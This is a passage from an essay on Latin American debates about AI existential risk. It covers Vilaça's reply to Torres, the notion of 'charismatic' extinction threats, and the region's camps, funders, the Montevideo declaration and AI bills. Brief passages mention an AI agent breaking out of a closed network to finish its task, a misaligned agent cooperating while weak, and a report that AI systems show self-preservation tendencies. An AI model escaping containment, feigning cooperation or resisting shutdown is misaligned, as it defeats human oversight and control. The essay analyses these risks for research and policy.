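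The second objection is that Torres never makes clear what a superintelligence is and only asks readers to imagine one. Vilaça adds that Torres offers no evidence that such a machine is a serious threat, and may have been swayed by its charisma. But Torres asks whether extinction by superintelligence would be bad, and we can judge that without knowing how likely it is, just as we can judge whether a murder would be wrong without knowing how probable it is. Vilaça relies on the same distinction between value and probability when he defends the article he wrote with Lavazza by stressing that its premise is hypothetical. He imagines an unavoidable extinction there in order to think about value, so he has no grounds to object when Torres uses a hypothetical extinction for the same purpose.

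The lack of a definition matters more in cases where nobody is killed. To judge the case in the last row of the table, a supporter of a further-loss view has to know whether the AI systems are conscious, what they value and how they live. Torres writes that the details of going extinct are "paramount", so Vilaça can fairly ask for more of them. His objection applies to this part of the argument but does not change the verdict on mass murder.

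### A bundle of seven movements

Vilaça's third target is TESCREAL, an acronym that Gebru and Torres coined for seven movements:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism, an early transhumanist movement that hoped for unlimited progress;
- singularitarianism, whose supporters expect a technological singularity and want to bring it about;
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading intelligence through the universe;
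- rationalism, here meaning an online community that tries to reason better and has long discussed AI risk;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Vilaça answers that it leads Torres into the fallacy of composition, which is attributing to a whole group what is true of its members. Torres is more cautious in the sentence Vilaça quotes, suggesting that one might classify "versions of" these ideologies as pro-extinctionist. But Vilaça is right that the label makes it easy to generalise. For example, someone who joins the effective altruists to pay for mosquito nets may have no opinion about posthumans.

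The differences can disappear in Torres's own writing. In July 2025, Torres reported that Peter Thiel wants to transform his body but would rather keep it than become a computer program. In November, the introduction to Torres (2025), *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, gave Thiel and Elon Musk as examples of technology magnates and said that many such magnates see replacing humans with digital posthumans as progress. An editor may have written that introduction, but the article appeared under Torres's name.

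The argument about superintelligence does not depend on the label, since readers could still distinguish and apply the three positions if Torres deleted all seven names. The objection is a bigger problem for Torres's claim that pro-extinctionism is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley, because that claim depends on how many people hold the view. Quotations from individuals are better evidence for this than their membership of a bundle, and Torres provides several. One is from the Google co-founder Larry Page, who calls digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky, who said he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to bring about superintelligences that cared for one another and had fun. But Yudkowsky campaigns to stop companies from building a superintelligence, because he expects a real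 one to be nothing like that.

### Digital eugenics

The last objection concerns Vilaça personally. In the footnote about *Human Extinction and AI*, Torres objects to the sort of "digital eugenics" that the article explores. Elsewhere, Torres writes that digital eugenicists "want to do away with biology altogether", by uploading their minds to computers or creating AI systems to replace us. Vilaça replies that he and Lavazza never proposed this.

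On Torres's definition, Vilaça is largely right. Lavazza and Vilaça call human extinction undesirable, treat the successors as a last resort and hope that they will bring biological life back. They had already told Erler in 2024 that they did not want to hasten extinction. Torres does have some support in one passage, where they write that if people could create artificial consciousness, they might consider a large project of replacement to achieve a more just and less violent society. Lavazza and Vilaça say that this is out of reach today and then turn to humanity's survival as "a different case", so the idea does not seem to depend entirely on an emergency. However, they mention it only in passing, as a possibility.

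Parts of Lavazza and Vilaça's article are uncomfortably close to eugenics in its older sense, the attempt to improve humanity by deciding which traits and which people should be passed on. They discuss which individuals deserve a copy, whether criminals should have one, and how to keep antisocial tendencies out of the new population. Vilaça denies that they advocated replacing humanity with descendants "who would be superior". They may not have advocated it, but the original article does say that the successors would potentially be morally better than us. Their reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024), repeats that the successors would potentially be superior, at least at first, because they would lack some of our selfish and aggressive tendencies.

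This does not make them eugenicists in the historical sense. Governments that practised eugenics sterilised or killed living people. A programmer who leaves aggression out of a robot harms nobody in that way, and anyone who builds a robot has to give it some dispositions. But ranking living people by who deserves a copy would need a much better defence than the article provides. Torres could have made this criticism without the word "eugenics", and Vilaça would have found it harder to answer.

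Vilaça also complains that Torres uses the word often, and that it condemns a view before anyone has examined it. Torres's Truthdig essay, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, supports the complaint. In it, Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind concern about AI safety. If they had such an agenda, readers would have good reason to ask what future the two men want, but would still have to judge separately whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

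Torres does not appear to have published a reply to Vilaça, but is still working on the subject. In *Call for Abstracts*, Torres invites papers for an ethics journal on the idea that AGI should replace humanity.

### Tigers, mole-rats and Skynet

Vilaça's accusation that Torres fell for a threat's charisma draws on Agar and Vilaça (2025), *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. Agar had presented the idea in a bioethics seminar, *The Big Problem with Charismatic Extinction Threats*. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for a quality that makes people treat someone as if he had superhuman powers. Conservationists use the word for species such as the Siberian tiger, which attracts much more concern than the sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça apply it to ways humanity might end. Their main example is Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator*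 films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If people worry too much about Skynet, they have less worry left for climate change, which has hardly any charisma. They then distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic causes of increased worry about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a report that the climate is warming faster than scientists expected. An extrinsic cause, such as a good film, changes how much people worry without giving them evidence.

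The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus nearly wipes out humanity, is an extrinsic cause. The fungus belongs to a group that infects no fish, amphibians or mammals, so viewers have little reason to worry. If researchers found that warming had helped it infect mice, their finding would be an intrinsic cause.

The distinction is useful, but it does not establish that people worry too much about superintelligence. Agar and Vilaça accept that superintelligence is possible and might come soon, and they say they have not estimated how probable it is. Without an estimate, they can show that films increase worry but not that the worry is excessive. They make the same point about climate change, where a disaster film with bad science may have brought public concern closer to the level the danger warrants.

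Films can also make a danger look silly. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and therefore wrongly dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would give, which would also make it easier for people to create dangerous technologies. Readers who find Skynet absurd have not yet considered the version of the risk that philosophers defend, since the machine in Bostrom's argument needs neither self-awareness nor hatred.

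It is also unclear whether worrying more about one risk makes people worry less about others. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe did not make people less concerned about AI's present harms. Agar and Vilaça acknowledge that humanity as a whole might worry more, and that its 8.1 billion people can divide the work, so a cancer researcher may leave climate change to others. The argument for a trade-off is stronger for money and experts' time, which are scarcer.

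### Imagination insurance

Agar and Vilaça recommend "imagination insurance". Before an insurer prices a holiday policy, it lists what could go wrong, including dull mishaps such as lost luggage. They argue that humanity should likewise list as many causes of extinction as possible before deciding which to prepare for. They think Hollywood has narrowed people's imaginations, and want stories from elsewhere. Agar recalls visiting Tonga in 2019 and hearing people discuss their future in a way that was completely unfamiliar to him. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro had done something similar in Brazil, although Agar and Vilaça do not mention them.

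The proposal requires few resources and could reveal dangers that experts have missed. But a list of dangers does not show how much to worry about each one. Agar and Vilaça write that a group of friends could think up many horrible ends for humanity in an hour, most of which would deserve little worry, and more imagination will produce more of these too. They leave the sorting to a later stage, when people look at the evidence.

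At that stage, there will be much better evidence about some threats than others. Suppose a government has 100 units of money to spend on preventing two equally terrible disasters. Each unit spent on a disaster lowers its probability by half a percent of its original level. Scientists have measured the first disaster's probability at 2 percent. The second's is either 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and the government considers these equally likely, so the average is 5.05 percent.

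| What the government does | Expected fall in risk |
|---|---|
| Spends everything on the first disaster, because its evidence is better | 1.00 percentage point |
| Spends everything on the second, because its average probability is higher | 2.53 points |
| Spends 5 units on finding out the second disaster's probability, then 95 on whichever is larger | 2.85 points |

The worst choice here is to ignore the second disaster because the evidence is poor, and the best is to pay for better evidence. Real studies rarely settle such questions, and the first money spent on a problem usually helps more than the last, so a real government would divide its budget. It would also have to decide whether the disasters are equally bad. If only one of them could kill everybody, someone with a further-loss view would give it far more weight than someone who counts only the deaths.

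### What would count as evidence

Agar and Vilaça say little about what evidence should make people worry more about superintelligence. They suggest ChatGPT's achievements are in themselves a reason to worry a bit more, but they think language models are still far from Skynet. Nuclear launch codes, for example, are unlikely to appear in a language model's training text or be inferable from it. This reasoning leaves out what a model could find out after training, such as launch codes that an agent might obtain by breaking into computers.

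Tests of AI agents would be better evidence, because they show what a system does and not only what text it was trained on. If an agent was told to stay inside a closed network and broke out to finish its task, that would be an intrinsic cause for worrying more, by Agar and Vilaça's definition. It would also support the third and fourth premises of the risk argument, about instrumental means and the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. Corrêa's grid with an off switch illustrates the same incentive, but on a scale too small to harm anyone.

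Good behaviour in such a test would be weaker evidence in the other direction, since under Shulman's inequality a misaligned agent may cooperate while it is too weak to win. Neither result would give a probability of extinction. Nor would either be a reason to worry less about climate change, because the evidence for it would be as strong as before. Researchers could learn more by repeating the test and changing one condition at a time to see whether the behaviour stopped.

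## The people, institutions and money that carried the ideas

Vilaça's work with foreign co-authors connected Latin America to the international debate, as did a joint doctorate, Catholic institutions, student groups and American philanthropy. Academic philosophers and student groups mostly used different channels, and they seem to have had little contact with each other.

### Universities

Corrêa wrote his thesis for a joint doctorate from PUCRS and the University of Bonn, which he received in June 2024. The arrangement linked PUCRS to German research, but it also made it easier for Corrêa, a philosopher who could build language models, to leave.

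PUCRS also brought foreign scholars to Brazil, holding an international colloquium on bioethics, neuroethics and AI ethics in May 2023 with more than 50 speakers from 13 countries, including China, India, Russia and South Africa. The resulting book, de Oliveira and Tauchen's *Bioética, Neuroética e Ética de IA* (2023), has ten chapters in Portuguese, eight in Spanish and five in English. Two chapters have "alignment" in their titles, Cinara Nahra's on AI alignment and the future of humanity and de Oliveira's decolonial critique. They appear beside chapters on aphasia, vaccine distribution and the medieval philosopher John Buridan. Alignment thus reached this audience as one more topic in applied ethics, at a university that had taught bioethics since 1988.

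Brazilian public money helped pay for this work. Rio Grande do Sul's state research foundation funded the book through the network for ethical and safe AI to which de Oliveira belongs, and the federal research council supported another of the projects behind the colloquium.

PUCRS is a Catholic university, and a Jesuit institute in the same state, the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, spread very different ideas about AI. It republished Elola's profile of Bostrom in 2016 and, in March 2023, an Argentine report on a declaration by Latin American AI researchers about jobs, culture and sovereignty. The institute brought both pieces to Portuguese-speaking readers without advocating either cause.

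### Camps, fellowships and a hackathon

Students were more likely to encounter the risk argument at a residential camp or on a short course, often alongside career advice. Condor Camp ran three camps for Brazilian university students. According to its *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, 4 percent of its alumni took jobs in AI safety, 23 percent did some research in the field and 25 percent worked on building its community. These figures have no comparison group, and students who apply are probably already interested in the subject. The organisers took the format to South Africa in November 2024.

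In January and February 2024, the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM) in Mexico City hosted an eight-week fellowship on catastrophic risks from AI. ITAM invited students from all over the world and let mentors work from abroad, so the fellowship did not necessarily train many Mexicans.

A Brazilian writer who mapped the region's AI safety groups in 2026 reports that both programmes have since closed. The programmes' own announcements are older than that account, so the closures cannot be confirmed from them.

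The largest group is now the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, or BAISH. According to BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, the group began in 2024, has more than 250 members in its WhatsApp community and depends on 16 volunteers. Its research fellowship, AISAR, took six scholars in the second half of 2025 and planned to take 15 in its next round. BAISH wants to reduce existential risk by finding talented Argentines and preparing them for useful jobs "locally or abroad". It has helped at least five members get full-time AI safety jobs at organisations such as Apart Research and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

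The 2026 map shows no university in the region with a laboratory for technical alignment research. That may need a small correction, because BAISH lists a sister organisation at the University of Buenos Aires, FAIR, that studies alignment, existential risk and how to evaluate AI systems. AISAR also announced a seminar on a university mailing list in October 2025. Neither fact shows that the university has created permanent posts in the field, the main gap reported in the map.

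In 2026 Apart Research held a weekend AI safety hackathon with 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes the Colombian site, which Gelves organised in six weeks without pay. He received 179 applications, 33 people came, and 25 of them submitted a report. Most had never done AI safety research.

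Colombian teams won all three prizes reserved for Latin America. One team from Bogotá compiled a dataset of attacks that illegal armed groups had carried out with modified commercial drones. Another winning team from Bogotá studied which steps in a model's reasoning lead to a socially biased answer. A project that tested models for bias in transitional justice, the legal process for dealing with crimes committed during a conflict, received an honourable mention. The final day was also a national election day, and one of the strongest applicants could not attend because they had to work at the polls.

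The site cost about $3,430, and Apart Research paid all but $400. Gelves thinks his lack of time limited the work more than a lack of money or talent did. But his best technical mentors took part online, because most of Colombia's leading technical AI safety researchers live abroad.

### Who paid

The main funder was Open Philanthropy, an American organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Condor Camp* (2023) and *Condor Camp* (2024) record two grants to the Brazilian camps, worth $953,662 together. With the Mexican fellowship, the total is about $1.34 million, so the 2026 map's estimate that Open Philanthropy spent roughly $800,000 on building up AI safety work in the region is too low.

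Two other recipients work partly in the region: Tlön, the translation group in Buenos Aires, and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG). ORCG, founded in February 2023 and based in Spain, advises governments in Spanish-speaking countries. The grants it received appear in Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* and Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (2024). Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money.

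| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, 2023 | Camps for Brazilian students | $301,197 | Open Philanthropy |
| Condor Camp, 2024 | Camps for Brazilian students | $652,465 | Open Philanthropy |
| Angela Aristizábal | AI risk programme at ITAM | $390,155 | Open Philanthropy |
| ORCG | AI policy in the EU and Latin America | $110,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| ORCG, 2024 | Website on AI risk scenarios | $212,510 | Good Ventures |
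| Tlön | Translation | $653,072 | Good Ventures |

The six grants total about $2.3 million, but some of that money paid for work in or about other regions. The same funder also gave about $1.77 million to translators working in more than a dozen languages, including Spanish and Portuguese, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for Effective Altruism-Related Translation Projects*. It therefore supported the students and also paid for the translation of much of the vocabulary they learned.

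Donors' interests could determine which catastrophes a group studied. ORCG said in a fundraising appeal that it had funding for AI governance but might have to end all its other projects, including a plan to protect Brazil's food supply after a nuclear war and a biosecurity workshop in Mexico. It needed at least $55,000 within a month, about half of what it had received for AI policy. Nuclear war and pandemics are not obviously smaller concerns for Latin Americans than misaligned AI.

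Dependence on a few donors also makes the groups fragile. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a large source of money for effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022, projects in several countries slowed down or closed. BAISH lists $60,500 from four funders but says the money it had received could not pay salaries, so its directors donated the money to pay its part-time staff.

### Separate readers

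ORCG's report *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* shows which authors such groups rely on. Its chapter on the nature of global risk takes its definition of a catastrophe from a book that Bostrom co-edited, its list of dangers from Ord, and its discussion of the difficulty of aligning AI from Carlsmith. It also uses the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk society", in which progress produces the main dangers. The chapter does not cite Corrêa, de Oliveira, Vilaça or any of the other Latin American philosophers discussed here.

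The philosophers drew on many of the same foreign authors. Corrêa and de Oliveira wrote their first articles on the subject in 2020 and 2021, before BAISH or ORCG existed. Later works include Vilaça's reply to Torres, which was written after the groups were founded but does not draw on them in its argument. Nobody appears to have counted citations between the philosophers and the groups, so the two may be less separate than these examples suggest.

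A Brazilian who worked on Condor Camp wrote in 2023 that professors in Brazil, India and Mexico had discouraged newcomers from AI safety, warning them that it was unrigorous and resembled a doomsday cult. This evidence is anecdotal and dates from the months after FTX collapsed, when the movement's reputation was at its worst.

Language also keeps some people out. BAISH asks applicants to its introductory course in Buenos Aires to have good English. The Latin American Network for AI Safety, which launched online in June 2025 and was modelled on a European network, works in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Most of the region's philosophers who discuss Bostrom can read English, but 18 of the 23 chapters in the PUCRS volume are in Spanish or Portuguese, so foreign AI safety researchers are unlikely to read them.

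In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that four activities hold the international AI safety community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. The same activities recruit people and produce knowledge, so each reinforces the other. The Latin American groups follow this pattern closely, except that forecasting is much less prominent. Gelves's event was a prize competition that produced research and recruited newcomers, and he reported on it in a forum post. A philosophy professor in Porto Alegre gets little professional credit for any of these activities, and an article in *Veritas* does little to help a student who wants a job at Apart Research. These incentives may explain the separation between academic philosophers and AI safety groups better than any disagreement about superintelligence.

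### The Montevideo declaration

The region's computer scientists had their own forum, a Latin American meeting on AI called KHIPU, which took place in Montevideo from 6 to 10 March 2023. At the closing ceremony, participants presented the Montevideo Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. KHIPU's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2025) reports over 200 signers.

The text, which Fundación Vía Libre (2023) published with its news report, calls for AI that serves people and improves their working conditions. It says Latin Americans, who now often supply raw data or label it for low pay, should help create the technology. It also calls for stronger national sovereignty over AI, standards that classify systems by risk, and honesty from developers about what their systems can't do.

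The declaration does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. One clause could still apply to them, because it calls for ways to prevent, detect early and even suspend the use of technologies whose risks are unacceptable. Stuart Russell, who worries about AI escaping human control, signed the declaration. His signature shows that his concerns are compatible with the declaration's, but not that the other signers shared them.

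The researchers presented the declaration on 10 March, before the open letter asking for a six-month pause came out later that month. MercoPress' *Pause AI development* (2023) reported the letter on the 29th. Massare (2023) was therefore wrong to present the declaration as a Latin American response to the letter in *Automatización y dependencia*, an article in the Southern Cone edition of *Le Monde diplomatique*. Massare had assumed that the debate began in the north and that the south was responding.

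His article also describes "inteligencia artificial general" as multipurpose systems that generate text and images, which confuses AGI with generative AI. But his interviews explain the signers' priorities well. Luciana Benotti, a computational linguist in Córdoba, compared supplying data and receiving finished AI to exporting grain and importing processed food. Fernando Schapachnik, a computer scientist in Buenos Aires, said it no longer mattered whether the systems were truly intelligent, because an employer needs only something good enough to replace a worker. He was talking about jobs, but the risk argument also depends on distinguishing intelligence from capability.

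Sponsors covered the conference's costs of $266,835, and its speakers included researchers from Google, DeepMind and Apple. Its diversity committee recommended using Spanish and Portuguese as well as English in future, since language might be keeping people away.

In May 2023 Massare reported that the declaration had produced no immediate political response, but later that year governments cited it as a basis for part of their *Declaración de Santiago*. In 2024 ministers adopted a separate *Declaration of Montevideo*, which is easy to confuse with the researchers' text. They met again in Santo Domingo in June 2026 and approved a roadmap covering regulation, the future of work, vulnerable groups and the environment, according to the OECD's entry on the declaration.

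### What the laws took from Europe

Legislators borrowed mostly from the European Union. The main AI bills in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia, and the law in Peru, all follow the EU's AI Act in sorting uses of AI by risk. They prohibit some uses, require transparency in others and protect fundamental rights.

| Country | Instrument | Status as last reported in 2026 | Closest it comes to catastrophic risk |
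|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338 | Awaiting a vote in the lower house | Rules on general-purpose models, "systemic risk" and serious incidents; ban on autonomous weapons |
| Chile | Bill 16821-19 | Not yet law | No provision on loss of control |
| Peru | Law 31814 and a 2025 regulation | In force | Ban on autonomous weapons |
| Mexico | "Risk traffic light" bill | Not yet law | No provision on loss of control |
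| Colombia | Bill 043 of 2025 | Not yet law | No provision on loss of control |

Brazil's AI bill is the most detailed. MLex's *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year* (2025) reported that Brazil ended 2025 without an AI law in force, and there appears to be no sign that the bill had passed by early December 2026. Colombia has a separate bill on autonomous weapons.

None of the five addresses loss of control. The EU act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. Latin American legislators left this threshold out, and they had a reason to, since no company in the region trains frontier models and a foreign one might ignore the rule. But these countries can still decide what their hospitals and ministries buy, and they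 could require suppliers to show that people can correct a system and shut it down.

No Latin American government runs an institute that tests advanced models for catastrophic risks. In 2025 the Brazilian think tank CEBRI discussed one, which remains a proposal, in *Artificial Intelligence Safety & Opportunities Institute (AISO) in Brazil*. The title's pairing of safety with opportunities reflects a change in international politics after that year's AI summit in Paris, where governments put more emphasis on innovation and competitiveness.

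People have also begun to encounter the argument through the United Nations. A text from the Universidad de Chile relays a report that calls for a UN-led framework for AGI. The report warns that AI systems already show tendencies towards self-preservation, which could lead to uncontrollable results. Chilean officials who read it will see Bostrom's third premise presented as an observation about existing systems, which they can accept without accepting longtermism or transhumanism.

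### Diffusion, misplaced ideas and digestion

The simplest account of this history is diffusion, in which ideas spread outwards from a few rich centres, but it explains only part of what happened. If it were right, ideas would arrive late and somewhat diluted, and talented people and citations would move towards the centre. Most of the student programmes fit this pattern, since their courses and money came from abroad and many of their successful members found work there. The late Brazilian edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also fits. Diffusion doesn't account for the Montevideo declaration, which came before the letter it was supposed to answer, or for Lavazza and Vilaça's article on successors, which drew replies from philosophers abroad. It also doesn't explain why bioethicists working from texts that contained the argument used other parts of them.

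The Brazilian critic Roberto Schwarz offered a different account in his 1973 essay "As ideias fora do lugar" ("Ideas out of place"). Nineteenth-century Brazilians professed European liberalism while their economy relied on slavery. Talk of free and equal individuals hid the exploitation of workers in Europe, but it matched appearances there because workers signed contracts, whereas in Brazil it didn't match even appearances. Free people without land depended on favours from landowners, and both sides used liberal phrases to dignify the arrangement. On this account, an imported idea keeps its wording and prestige but is used for a different purpose.

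The AI bills partly fit this account. The EU can expect foreign companies to follow its rules because they want access to its market, but a small country does not gain that power by copying the rules. Some of the longtermists' language was also misplaced. The Condor Camp organiser recalled that people running such projects were uncomfortable talking about future generations in countries with urgent problems. They found it easier to begin with the damage COVID-19 had done to schools, health care and the economy.

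Maria Sylvia de Carvalho Franco objected in 1976 that liberal ideas were perfectly in place in Brazil, because slavery and European industry belonged to the same capitalist economy. Something similar could be said of AI risk arguments in Latin America, since the region's data workers and lithium mines are already part of the AI industry. The risk argument also differs from liberalism, which described how a society worked and was false of Brazil. The risk argument is about an event that would affect Brazil wherever it began, so it could be correct even if it sounded out of place in São Paulo.

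In his *Manifesto Antropófago* ("Cannibalist Manifesto") of 1928, the modernist poet Oswald de Andrade proposed that Brazilians devour foreign culture and turn it into something of their own, rather than imitate or refuse it. His model was the Tupi, who were said to eat brave enemies to absorb their strength. The 2026 map recommends this approach to AI safety and predicts that people will choose what to take, change it, and produce something that the original authors lacked.

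By that standard, the best case is technical. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a set of hostile prompts in English and Portuguese about different minority groups. They found that how often a model refuses harmful requests can vary sharply with the group targeted. The method was foreign, but the result is useful to any developer whose model insults some groups but not others. The Colombian work on drones and transitional justice also applied imported methods to problems its authors knew well.

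The philosophical cases are weaker. Corrêa and de Oliveira's combination of Bostrom and Heidegger was new, but it did not solve the alignment problem, and Corrêa did not use it when he built his own models. In writing about "moral alignment", de Oliveira asks whose values a system should learn, which the technical literature often neglects, but the concept does not replace that literature. Reading gradual disempowerment as a form of dependency is stronger than either, because it gives Latin Americans their own reason to take the danger seriously, although the two ideas differ on who benefits.

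Oswald's image of eating foreign ideas also assumes that the people who adopt them choose which ones. ORCG had worked on nuclear winter and biological risks as well as AI, but when it appealed for funds, it had secured money to continue only its AI work.
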